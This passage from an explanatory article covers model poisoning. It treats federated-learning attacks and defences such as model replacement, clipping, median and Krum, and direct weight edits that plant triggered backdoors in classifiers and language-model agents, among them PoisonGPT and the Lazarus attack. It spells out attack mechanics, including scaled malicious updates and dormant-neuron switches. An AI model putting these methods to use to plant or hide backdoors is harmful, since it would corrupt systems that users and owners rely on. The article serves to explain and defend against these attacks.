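# Model poisoning and periodic auditing: how trained models are tampered with, checked and protected

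## What model poisoning is and where it can happen

Model poisoning means deliberately changing a machine-learning model's weights, or the updates that form them, so that the model fails or behaves as an attacker intends. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model computes. A large language model has billions of them, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do with a given input, as a programmer can with code. Someone who can change the weights can therefore change the model's behaviour without adding suspicious code.

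Model poisoning can now do more harm because companies connect language models to tools, so a model's output can be a command that edits files, runs a program or spends money. Software that works this way is called an agent. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever controls the weights controls the agent.

### From training to serving

A training run starts from some initial weights, *w*₀, and changes them a little at a time. In each step the training program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error and computes an update (written Δ), a change to the weights that should make the error smaller. After *T* steps the weights are

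*w*_T = *w*₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

A model poisoner directly corrupts one or more of the updates Δ, or overwrites *w* during training or at any time afterwards. Someone who tampers with the training examples instead causes an unaltered program to compute bad updates.

In ordinary training, one organisation computes every update. In federated learning, many participants compute updates on their own data and a server combines them, so the server accepts changes to the model from machines it does not control.

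Training a large model takes a long time, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment. When training ends, the developer picks a checkpoint and stores it with the other files the model needs: a configuration, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes) and the code that loads everything. Each of these files is a model artefact. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* points out that a change to any of them can alter what the model does. OWASP is a non-profit organisation for software security, and the Exchange is its open guide to AI security.

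The next stage after storage is distribution. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others upload the files to a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. People then fine-tune the downloaded model (train it further on a smaller dataset), quantize it (store the weights at lower precision, to fit cheaper hardware) or merge it with other models. They can also leave the base model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies how it behaves. Zeng and colleagues point out that users often run one of these derivatives rather than the original release. In the last stage, serving, a server loads the weights into memory and answers requests.

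Who can check a model's weights depends on who runs and trains the model. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, a customer uses a hosted model and leaves the model and its servers to the supplier. In the second, an organisation runs a model obtained from outside and must protect the integrity of the files. In the third, an organisation trains or adapts a model and is also responsible for the data, the training pipeline and the decision to release. Many products combine all three, so the guide advises recording who is responsible for each component.

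### How NIST and OWASP use the term

Two reference works define model poisoning, but their definitions differ in scope. The first, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the United States standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. Data poisoning requires control of some of the training data, while model poisoning "operates through model control", meaning control of the model's parameters, or weights. Both are types of poisoning.

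This definition is unclear in some cases. The NIST glossary places all poisoning in the training stage, yet the chapter on model poisoning includes modifying a model that is already trained. The chapter also covers suppliers who add malicious code to a model, and an attack that targets the randomness used in training to lower accuracy on classes the attacker chooses. For generative models, the taxonomy lists model poisoning only as a supply-chain attack, in which a developer builds on someone else's pre-trained model that is already poisoned.

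OWASP sorts by place instead. Its "broad model poisoning" has three development-time types:

- data poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the data a model learns from;
- development-environment poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the weights or the code, configuration and libraries that produce them;
- supply-chain poisoning, in which the victim obtains a model that an attacker has already manipulated.

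The OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* adds a fourth type, in which the attacker alters the weights inside the live system. OWASP counts data poisoning as a kind of model poisoning, while NIST treats the two as separate. OWASP's second type also includes malware hidden in model files, which most security teams would treat as a different problem that needs different tools.

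From here on, model poisoning means manipulating weights or updates at any point from the first training step to the running server. This definition follows NIST in treating data poisoning separately and OWASP in including the live system. It covers tampering with the training code if that corrupts the updates, and malware in a model file only if the malware goes on to change the weights.

A recipient who sees only the finished weights of a supplier's model may have no way to tell whether a fault came from poisoned data or a direct edit to the weights. The recipient could not have prevented either. OWASP AI Exchange notes that only whoever holds the weights when they are manipulated can protect them, which leaves the recipient with supply-chain checks and tests of the finished model.

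### Attacks that resemble it

Data poisoning is the attack most closely related to model poisoning, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from October 2025, best illustrates how it differs. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. This result contradicted what many people had assumed, that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

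Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the result does not show what a subtler one would require. But it does show how little access data poisoning can require. The attacker only has to get documents into the collection, for instance by buying lapsed web domains that a published dataset still links to, as Vassilev and colleagues describe. Access is harder to get for model poisoning, which requires write access to weights or updates. Once attackers have it, they don't depend on the training program picking up their material, and editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons (its individual computing units) can be enough, as Zeng and colleagues found.

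Prompt injection leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Because the malicious instruction is in the input, a defender who controls the input can try to filter it out. With poisoned weights, the input may contain only a harmless-looking name or date. Like prompt injection, tampering with a database from which a model retrieves documents changes the model's answers but not its weights.

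Hiding malicious code in a model file is an ordinary software attack. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry instructions that the computer executes while loading the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware scanners, which look for such instructions, as the first line of defence against this threat. A scan for code won't detect poisoned weights, because they are numbers rather than instructions.

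Stealing a model's weights violates secrecy but, unlike poisoning, leaves the model's integrity intact, so the original works as before. Theft requires read access to the weights file, while poisoning requires write access, and a well-run system grants these separately. Theft can still help someone prepare other attacks, because they can experiment on a private copy without limits or monitoring.

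### General degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

Attackers want different things from a poisoned model. The crudest aim is general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything until its owner stops using it. A targeted error is narrower. For example, a fraud detector might pass one company's transactions and judge the rest correctly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish targeted errors from backdoors, while OWASP AI Exchange treats the two as one. The distinction is useful because a targeted error affects inputs that would have turned up anyway, whereas a backdoor makes the model misbehave when the attacker, or an event the attacker has foreseen, supplies the trigger.

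An ordinary accuracy test counts a model's mistakes on a sample of normal inputs. If a model answers 90% of 10,000 test questions correctly, the statistical uncertainty in that figure is about 0.3 percentage points, so poisoning that lowers accuracy to 80% is easy to detect. Vassilev and colleagues judge that standard performance metrics usually expose this sort of attack, though they would rather stop it during training than discover it in use. A drop of a few tenths of a point could pass for noise, but it would do the attacker little good.

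Now suppose the model fails only when a trigger is present, and one normal input in a million contains it. The chance that the 10,000 questions include such an input is about 1%. If they do, the mistake changes the score by only 0.01 percentage points, and nobody investigates. A careful attacker will choose an even rarer trigger. The test also misses a targeted error when the affected cases are few or missing from the test set.

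OWASP AI Exchange gives an example in which an attacker relabels pictures of houses as fighter planes in the training data of a missile's camera system. A good test set contains houses and may well catch this. If the attacker relabels only houses with a white cross on the door, the test set will contain none, and the attacker can later paint a cross on a real house so that the system mistakes it for a plane. The example concerns data poisoning, but tests can miss direct edits to the weights for the same reason. Adding more test questions of the same kind barely helps. The tester has to look for inputs that don't come up in normal use, or examine something other than the model's answers.

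### Points of attack

Someone can interfere at six places in the equation for the weights and the path from training to serving. In the table, an insider is someone with legitimate access inside the organisation that holds the model, and an intruder is anyone who breaks in.

| Point of attack | What the attacker must be able to write to | Who could do so | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training | One participant's update, before the server combines it with the others | A participant; an intruder on a participant's machine | The unusual update, if the server can see and keep individual updates; otherwise only its effect on the combined model |
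| Training run | The training code, settings or libraries, or the weights inside the running job | An insider; a supplier of software; an intruder | Code history and job logs; perhaps an unexplained jump between two checkpoints |
| Stored checkpoint | The storage that holds the weights | An insider; an intruder | A file that no longer matches its recorded fingerprint; access logs |
| Release and download | The model files before the recipient gets them | The supplier; an intruder in the supplier's account or on the hub | A failed signature check, if the change came after signing; no such sign if the supplier is the attacker |
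| Adaptation and conversion | The adapter, the fine-tuned or quantized copy, or the tool that makes it | A supplier of derivatives; an insider; an intruder | Differences from the base model, mixed in with the legitimate ones |
| Serving | The weights in the live system | An insider with administrator rights; an intruder | Possibly nothing on disk, if the change is only in memory; system logs and changed behaviour |

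The type of evidence differs from row to row, and so do the methods for finding it. An integrity check tests whether a file is identical to the approved one, normally by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when the file does. This works well for a stored checkpoint, but it is useless if the approved file was already bad, as when someone downloads a model from a dishonest supplier. Provenance, the record of where an artefact came from and what people did to it, helps to show whom the recipient is trusting, if the record is true.

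Other methods examine the model itself. A behavioural audit runs the model on chosen inputs. A weight audit examines its stored numbers, sometimes by comparing them with a reference model, which is a trusted earlier or original version. Both audits can wrongly flag clean models, and the share of clean models an audit flags is its false positive rate. The exposure window is the time between a manipulation and its detection, during which the organisation keeps using, copying and perhaps fine-tuning the manipulated model.

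### Real attacks and demonstrations

Poisoning is hard to carry out because it requires some control over training, and Vassilev and colleagues list only a few real cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, which Microsoft withdrew in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many near-identical samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify it. All three were cases of data poisoning, in which the attackers fed bad inputs to systems that kept learning from new data and did not edit the models' weights.

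OWASP AI Exchange reports that public model hubs have repeatedly carried models with malicious code in pickle and similar formats. This is malware, not model poisoning, but the incidents show that attackers upload harmful models and can reach victims' machines through these hubs.

The public cases of tampering with model weights in these works are all demonstrations. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to assert one chosen falsehood, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues report that the edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. They all work at Microsoft, and they published their own method for planting a backdoor in November 2026. Microsoft had not seen anyone use that technique in the wild, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information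 security at the firm Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justified preparation but that talk of "sleeper agents" went beyond the evidence.

He has a point, but Microsoft's statement offers limited reassurance because it covers only one new technique and what one company has noticed. A backdoor that is never triggered produces no incident to investigate, and one that is triggered may look like an ordinary model mistake or a prompt injection unless somebody examines the weights. The known cases might also involve other kinds of attack because attackers who want quick results have had easier options than editing weights. Malicious code in a model file runs as soon as the victim loads it, and prompt injection requires no write access.

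## Poisoned updates in training shared by many participants

In federated learning, an attacker can change a model's updates just by taking part. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists uses of federated learning that include next-word prediction in Google's Gboard phone keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. The data stays on the participants' own phones or servers, which protects their privacy but prevents the central server from checking what a participant trained on, or whether it trained at all.

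### One round of federated averaging

A round begins when the server picks some of the participants and sends them the current global weights, *w*ₜ. Each participant trains the model on its own data for a few passes and sends back an update, the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received. The server averages the updates, counting participants with more data more heavily, and adds the average to the global weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, give a formula for this step, which for *n* participants reads

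*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + *η* · [ (*d*₁/*d*) Δ₁ + (*d*₂/*d*) Δ₂ + … + (*d*ₙ/*d*) Δₙ ]

Here Δₖ is the update from participant *k*, *d*ₖ is the number of training examples that participant holds, and *d* is the total across all participants. The server's learning rate, *η*, sets how much of the average the server applies. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the server can't observe how much data a participant has. If it uses the counts participants report, one of them can gain influence by overstating *d*ₖ.

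In cross-device training, the participants are phones or similar devices. There may be from a few thousand to billions of them, and the server picks a small fraction for each round. In cross-silo training, the participants are at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

### How one participant can control the average

Suppose ten participants hold equal amounts of data, *η* is 1, and one weight in the global model is currently 1.00. Nine honest participants propose to raise it by 0.02 each, and a malicious one sends +20. The average is (9 × 0.02 + 20) / 10 = 2.018, so the new weight is 3.018. With only the honest participants, it would have been 1.02. The formula doesn't limit how far one participant can move the weight, so an update of +2,000 would have moved it by about 200.

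Weighting the participants' updates differently doesn't protect the model. If the server multiplies the attacker's update by a fixed fraction, the attacker can divide the update by the same fraction before sending it. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear combination of updates, including any weighted average, can tolerate even one participant who sends arbitrary values.

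Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this weakness for an attack called model replacement, which installs a model of the attacker's choice. The attacker first trains *X*, a version of the global model that still does its normal job but also contains a backdoor. The aim is to make the server's next set of weights equal to *X*. With equal amounts of data, the server computes

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + (*η*/*n*) · (Δₘ + *S*)

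where Δₘ is the malicious update and *S* is the sum of the honest ones. Putting *X* on the left and solving for Δₘ gives

Δₘ = (*n*/*η*) · (*X* − *w*ₜ) − *S*

The attacker doesn't know *S*. Late in training, however, the honest updates are small and partly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore *S* and send

Δₘ ≈ (*n*/*η*) · (*X* − *w*ₜ)

The attacker multiplies the change it wants by *n*/*η*, which undoes the server's averaging. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the same factor in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of federated poisoning, and add that attackers usually have to estimate it because participants rarely know *n* or *η*. The +20 in the example comes from this kind of attack. The attacker wants the weight to be 3.00, so it needs a change of 2.00, which it multiplies by ten. The result misses 3.00 by 0.018, which is the honest participants' contribution.

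Shejwalkar and colleagues report that model replacement made the backdoor in a next-word prediction model work more than 90% of the time. They also describe an attack by Bhagoji and colleagues in which a single participant made a model misclassify one chosen input every time. Both results are for systems that combine participants' updates by plain averaging, which Shejwalkar and colleagues said in 2021 was the only method that working federated systems used.

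### Robust aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with a calculation that a few extreme updates can't dominate.

The simplest is norm clipping. The server measures the length of each update (its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shrinks any update longer than a threshold *M* to length *M*. Then it averages the updates as before. With a threshold of 0.1, the malicious +20 becomes +0.1 and the new weight is 1.028. Clipping limits the size of a malicious update but doesn't change its direction or identify the attacker. If *f* of the *n* participants are malicious, they can contribute at most *fM*/*n* to each round's average, but these contributions may add up over hundreds of rounds.

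For each weight separately, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the proposed changes. In the example the middle value is 0.02, so the new weight is 1.02, the same as it would be without the attacker.

The trimmed mean also treats every weight separately. The server sorts the proposed changes, drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves eight values of 0.02, so the weight again becomes 1.02. But the server has to decide in advance how many to drop. If it drops one from each end and two of the ten participants send +20, one of the bad values stays in the average and the weight jumps to about 3.52.

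Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *f* is the number of malicious participants the server expects. It then adopts the update with the lowest total and discards the rest. With *f* set to 1 in the example, an honest update has seven neighbours at distance zero, so its total is 0, while the malicious update's total is about 2,794. The new weight is 1.02. The variant Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals, and Bulyan combines Krum with trimming.

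Apart from clipping, these rules all treat whatever most participants send as honest. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, explain that this requires an honest majority because the honest updates become the outliers if most participants are malicious. Zhang and colleagues give the exact conditions in *SoK*, where *n* is the number of participants and *f* the number who are malicious. The median and the trimmed mean require 2*f* + 1 < *n*, Krum requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, and Bulyan requires *n* to be at least 4*f* + 3, so it tolerates only about a quarter of participants being malicious. Zhang and colleagues list the median's condition for norm clipping too, though Shejwalkar and colleagues consider that clipping has no established theoretical guarantee.

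The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Clipping needs about as much as plain averaging. Krum compares every pair of updates across all the model's weights, which takes about 12.5 million comparisons for a round of 5,000 participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues judge this to be too much computation for large services.

### Why honest updates can look suspicious

The example was easy because the nine honest participants agreed. Real participants have different data, so they propose different changes. Suppose one of the nine is the only participant whose users write in Welsh, and it proposes +0.30. Krum, the median and a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end all exclude this update, and clipping at 0.1 removes two thirds of it. The model then learns little or no Welsh, although nobody attacked it. An attacker could also send +0.30, and the server could not tell from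 the number alone which update was honest.

Many of the theoretical guarantees avoid this difficulty by assuming that every participant's data come from the same distribution. Li and colleagues report that Krum, the median and similar rules become much weaker when the distributions differ, because the natural variation among honest updates hides malicious ones.

The rules can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated participants. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, while Krum reached 46.9%, presumably because it keeps one participant's update in each round and discards the rest. Multi-Krum, which keeps several, reached 86.2%.

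Attackers can also send honest updates in some rounds and poisoned ones in others, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study in *EnCAgg*. A server that discards the same number of updates every round will then discard honest ones when few are poisoned and accept poisoned ones when many are. Sorting the updates into two groups and keeping the larger also fails, because in a round without an attack it discards a smaller group that is honest too. *EnCAgg* proposes that the server judge participants by comparing them with at least two others it knows it can trust.

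FLTrust, an earlier method, uses trusted data instead of trusted participants. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives more influence to updates that point in the same direction as its own update. This removes the need for an honest majority, but the server has to collect representative data, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

### Attacks that stay within the honest range

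In later attacks, each malicious update stays within the normal spread of honest updates so that it doesn't stand out, and the damage builds up across many participants or many rounds.

Such attacks can succeed even when a rule's result is proven to stay close to the honest average. Suppose the honest average is +0.02 and the rule guarantees an error of at most 0.05. The result can still be −0.03, which moves the weight in the wrong direction. One of the attacks in *SoK* exploits this. The danger grows as training nears its end and the honest updates get smaller.

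The same benchmark covers 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 combinations of dataset, training method and data distribution. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, subtle attacks did the most damage. On CIFAR-10, random noise and reversing the sign of an update were among the most effective attacks. A defence that works against a sophisticated attack may therefore fail against a crude one, so developers have to test against both.

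*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which each malicious participant works alone and knows only what an ordinary participant would know. Earlier attacks of this kind mostly required malicious participants to share information and agree on an update. With 20% of participants malicious, accuracy on MNIST under plain averaging fell by 81.4 percentage points, from 95.0% to 13.6%, which is little better than guessing among ten digits. Accuracy fell by 12.2 points with the median, 12.5 with Multi-Krum and 15.2 with the trimmed mean.

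Some of the more elaborate defences did far worse than these. FLAME, which filters out unusual updates before averaging, lost 79.2 points, and SignGuard, which groups updates by their pattern of plus and minus signs, lost 81.2. Mouri and colleagues explain that such defences look for outliers and XFED doesn't produce any. If a filter removes nothing harmful before the server averages the updates, the result will be close to plain averaging. FLTrust, which compares updates with an outside standard, lost 7.4 points.

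The table compares what each rule should tolerate with what happened in experiments. The figures in the last two columns come from separate tests on CIFAR-10, with different models and numbers of participants.

| Rule | Malicious participants tolerated out of 100, in theory | Accuracy with uneven data and no attack (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Percentage points lost to XFED, 20% malicious (Mouri and colleagues) |
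|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 86.6% | 76.5 |
| Norm clipping | No agreed guarantee | 86.6% | No figure |
| Median | 49 | 84.2% | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 49 | 86.6% | 51.2 |
| Krum | 48 | 46.9% | No figure |
| Multi-Krum | 48 | 86.2% | 21.9 |
| Bulyan | 24 | 81.1% | No figure |
| FLTrust | Does not rely on a majority | No figure | 8.8 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum should tolerate a malicious share well above 20%, yet all three lost more than 20 points at that level. The theory concerns how far attackers can move the result of a single round, but small errors in the same direction can probably still ruin a model over the 255 rounds of this experiment.

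Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust when the server can gather clean data, and Multi-Krum otherwise, provided that fewer than 20% of participants are malicious. FLTrust is sensitive to the choice of that data. Its accuracy on a set of shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as they made the server's dataset increasingly unbalanced between classes.

Newer defences have done better in some tests. In Shome and Eiers's method, the server compresses each update and measures how the compression distorts it, since compression tends to distort honest and malicious updates differently. With 9 of 25 participants malicious, the method had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and came within 1.7 points of the best in the other 11. But all the participants had similar data, so the experiment didn't test how well the method works when honest participants' updates differ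 because their data does.

### How many participants can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, object that much of this research assumes attackers who are unlikely to exist in practice. Earlier studies of attacks that lower general accuracy assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach even 25%.

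They argue that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.01% of devices for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device to alter its update, and 0.1% for data poisoning, which only requires feeding the device bad data. For Gboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones. These would cost $2.5 million at their assumed price of $25 each, and the attacker would also have to modify the phones, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or faking ad clicks. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach a much larger share, but could probably also take over the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

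The paper then tested attacks at these shares of malicious participants, using images, handwriting and shopping records divided among 1,000 to 34,000 simulated participants. When the server used norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by no more than about one point. Clipping protected the model about as well as the other two rules, which need more computation. It did worse only in a much longer run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants malicious, where accuracy fell by just under 5 points with clipping and did not fall with the other two.

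Plain averaging also did better than earlier work had predicted. When 0.01% of participants were malicious, model poisoning reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on the shopping records. For handwriting, the paper reports a loss of ten points in its introduction but about two in its results. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this resilience to the way the server picks participants. In the handwriting experiment it picked 50 out of 34,000 each round, so at 0.01% it would pick a malicious participant in about one round in 200.

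This evidence is good for clipping but weak for plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, and they acknowledge that a single malicious update can wreck an unprotected model. A run could therefore score well even if its final model was useless. In practice, the provider would have to notice the damage and go back to an earlier checkpoint. The protection from picking few participants also shrinks as rounds get larger. They report that real rounds can include up to 5,000 participants. At that size, if 0.01% of participants are malicious, about two rounds in five include at least one.

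Mouri and colleagues agree that coordinating hundreds of thousands of hijacked phones is impractical, which is why they designed XFED to work without coordination. They argue that malware could spread through a faulty app or software update and then act on each phone independently. But they reject the idea that plain averaging is enough. They measured accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds instead of taking the best round. In a simulation with 50,000 participants, plain averaging lost 60.9 of its 71.1 points of accuracy.

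However, 10,000 of those participants were malicious. The lowest share in their main experiments was 1%, a hundred times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. They mention real malware campaigns as precedents but don't show that any reached such a share of a federated service's users. They also didn't test norm clipping by itself. Their results give good reason not to rely on plain averaging, but they don't refute the claim that clipping is enough when malicious participants are very rare.

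Fake participants might be cheaper than hijacked phones. Xie, Fang and Gong (2025), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, assume 20 fake participants for every 100 genuine ones, or about 17% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that a well-run service keeps fake accounts out. Aggregation experiments can't test that assumption, because it depends on how the service checks who joins.

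The same percentage of malicious participants also means fewer attackers in a small federation. In a service with 10,000 devices, 100 malicious ones make up 1%, while a single compromised member in a group of ten hospitals makes up 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups because the members are bound by contract and maintain their systems professionally. They add that data breaches at large organisations are usually brief and only steal information. However, all members of such a group take part in every round, so if it uses plain averaging, brief access at the right moment could be enough to send one scaled update. Clipping would at least limit what a single member could do, with almost no downside.

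The dispute also covers only attacks that lower general accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose these partly because a provider may not notice them. If a model reaches 80% accuracy and nobody knows that it could have reached 85%, the loss looks like the limit of the method. They did not measure backdoors at realistic shares, and they note that mislabelled training data alone can plant a backdoor despite the best available defences. The small accuracy losses they measured therefore don't rule out backdoors. Defences that follow each participant over several rounds, or require proof that it ran the agreed training, are meant to catch attacks that a rule applied to one round of updates can miss.

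## Direct edits to the weights of a trained model

An attacker who can write to a stored checkpoint can tamper with a model without influencing its training. The edit stays in place unless somebody changes the weights again, whereas in federated learning the attacker's update mixes with everyone else's and later rounds may undo it. The attacker needs no training data or training run, but does have to know which of several billion weights to change, because most random changes would do nothing useful or damage the whole model. Researchers have dealt with this problem by using parts of the model that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

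### A neuron that ordinary inputs leave at zero

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function replaces every negative sum with zero. If a neuron with this function receives two positive numbers and both its weights are −1, the sum is always negative, so the neuron always outputs zero and has no effect on the rest of the model.

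Suppose also that the first number is larger than the second in all ordinary inputs but smaller in one rare pattern, (1, 3). An attacker changes the second weight from −1 to +1.

| Input | Sum with weights (−1, −1) | Output | Sum with weights (−1, +1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), ordinary | −4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (4, 2), ordinary | −6 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (1, 3), rare pattern | −4 | 0 | +2 | 2 |

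The neuron now responds only to the rare pattern. The attacker then changes a second number, the weight that connects the neuron to the model's answer. Suppose the model classifies loan applications, and for the rare pattern it scores "reject" at 5 and "approve" at 1. With an outgoing weight of 10 towards "approve", the neuron's output of 2 adds 2 × 10 = 20 to that score, and "approve" wins by 21 to 5. On ordinary inputs the neuron adds 0 × 10 = 0, so the model's decisions stay the same and no test on those inputs can reveal the change.

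Real models don't separate the trigger from other inputs so cleanly. An unusual but innocent input such as (2, 2.1) gives a sum of 0.1, which adds 1 to the "approve" score and could change a close decision. The attacker therefore needs a neuron that responds very differently to the trigger than to other inputs, especially if the outgoing weight is large.

### Handcrafted backdoors in image classifiers

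*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) showed that such edits work in real image classifiers. Earlier attackers had mostly planted backdoors by poisoning the training data or code. Hong and colleagues considered a supplier who trains a model for a customer, or takes a ready-made one from a public collection, and edits it before handing it over. The supplier knows every weight but may not have the training data, and in that case uses a few similar images from the internet.

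To find parts the model could do without, they set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. They found many, and in one type of network they could manipulate about 90% of the individual filters (the small pattern detectors in its early layers) and lose less than 5% of accuracy. Among the spare neurons, they picked those that already reacted a little differently to the trigger, amplified the difference from layer to layer and connected the last ones to the answer they wanted. This created a path through the network that ordinary images barely activate.

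The tests covered handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and the faces of public figures, with four network designs. The trigger was usually a pattern of four by four pixels in a corner of the image. The edited models assigned at least 96% of the images with a trigger to the attacker's chosen class, and their accuracy on normal images fell by no more than about 3%. A customer who knew the original accuracy would notice a drop of close to 3% on a test of 10,000 images, but a customer who outsourced the training has only the edited model and nothing to compare it with.

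Hong and colleagues had to use a watermark instead of a corner pattern as the trigger for the network trained on faces. Its training pictures had nothing recognisable in the corners, so the network mostly ignored those areas, and an edit can only exploit information that reaches the edited neurons.

They argue that no defence can be complete, because an attacker who knows the defence can design the edit around it. They compare the problem to malicious code in a compiled program, which no tool can always find and remove automatically, and suggest that suppliers attach a cryptographic proof that they ran the agreed training. The argument against a complete defence rests on an analogy rather than a theorem, and it is strongest when the attacker knows which checks the recipient will run. The cryptographic proof would have to identify the exact file it covers, or someone could edit the weights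 afterwards.

### Changing a fact in a language model

A backdoor in a classifier only has to raise the score of one label, whereas a language model writes text. One way to edit a language model directly is to change a fact it has learned. Zeng and colleagues trace this method to Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 located weights in a model's middle layers that help it recall a fact and changed the fact with a rank-one update.

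The weights of such a layer form a matrix *W*, which turns an input vector *h* into *Wh*. A rank-one update adds a matrix made from just two vectors, *b* and *c*:

*W*′ = *W* + *b c*ᵀ, so that *W*′*h* = *Wh* + (*c* · *h*) *b*

The number *c* · *h* measures how far the input points in the direction *c*. If *c* is (0, 1), the input (3, 0) gives 0 and the layer's output doesn't change, while the input (0, 2) gives 2 and the layer adds 2*b*. To change a fact about a person, the editor chooses *c* to match the model's representation of that person and *b* to steer the output towards the new answer. Two vectors describe the whole change, although it can alter every number in the matrix. Unlike the neuron in the loan example, the update has no threshold, so the output shifts a little even for inputs that point only slightly along *c*.

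Mithril Security used rank-one editing for its 2023 demonstration with GPT-J-6B, which it named PoisonGPT. The edit introduced a targeted falsehood that needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about the subject and knew the right answer could have noticed it.

Later researchers used the same technique to plant backdoors. BadEdit, for example, stores a link between a trigger and a response as if it were another fact. Other edits use a whole concept as the trigger instead of a fixed word, or make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. But Zeng and colleagues note that edits that are spread across layers in this way lose exact control over the wording as the target text gets longer. This is a problem for computer commands, which usually fail if one character is wrong, but it hardly matters for false statements, since a paraphrase does the same harm.

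### What the Lazarus attacker can and can't do

Lazarus, an attack Zeng and colleagues published in November 2026, makes a model write an exact sequence of tokens, the units of text a language model processes. The attacker chooses a trigger and a payload, the action the trigger should set off. The attacker can change the checkpoint before somebody deploys it as an agent, but can't control the agent's instructions, the computer it runs on or its harness. The harness is the program that passes text to the model, extracts commands from its output and executes them.

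The trigger can be part of the user's request. For example, using the name of a company's code repository as the trigger would limit the attack to people working on that company's software. The trigger can also appear while the agent works, such as a server name in a program's output that shows the agent has reached a live system.

### Why fewer than ten neurons are enough

A language model carries each token through its layers as a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the closer the match, the higher that token's score. The three models in the study contain gated layers, in which neuron *n* computes

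*a*ₙ(*h*) = silu(*g*ₙ · *h*) × (*u*ₙ · *h*), where silu(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*))

and the layer as a whole outputs

*a*₁(*h*) *d*₁ + *a*₂(*h*) *d*₂ + … + *a*_N(*h*) *d*_N

Each neuron has three weight vectors. The gate *g*ₙ largely determines when the neuron is active, *u*ₙ scales its activity, and *d*ₙ is the direction it adds to the residual stream. silu(*z*) is close to zero when *z* is very negative and close to *z* when *z* is large and positive.

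The numbers from the loan example show how such a neuron can act as a switch. Let *g* and *u* both be (−1, 1). The rare pattern (1, 3) gives *z* = 2 and an activity of 3.52, while the ordinary input (3, 1) gives *z* = −2 and an activity of 0.48, only about a seventh as much. Making both vectors five times as long changes the activities to 100 and 0.0045, a ratio of more than 20,000. A gated neuron's activity never reaches exactly zero on such ordinary inputs, but it can get close.

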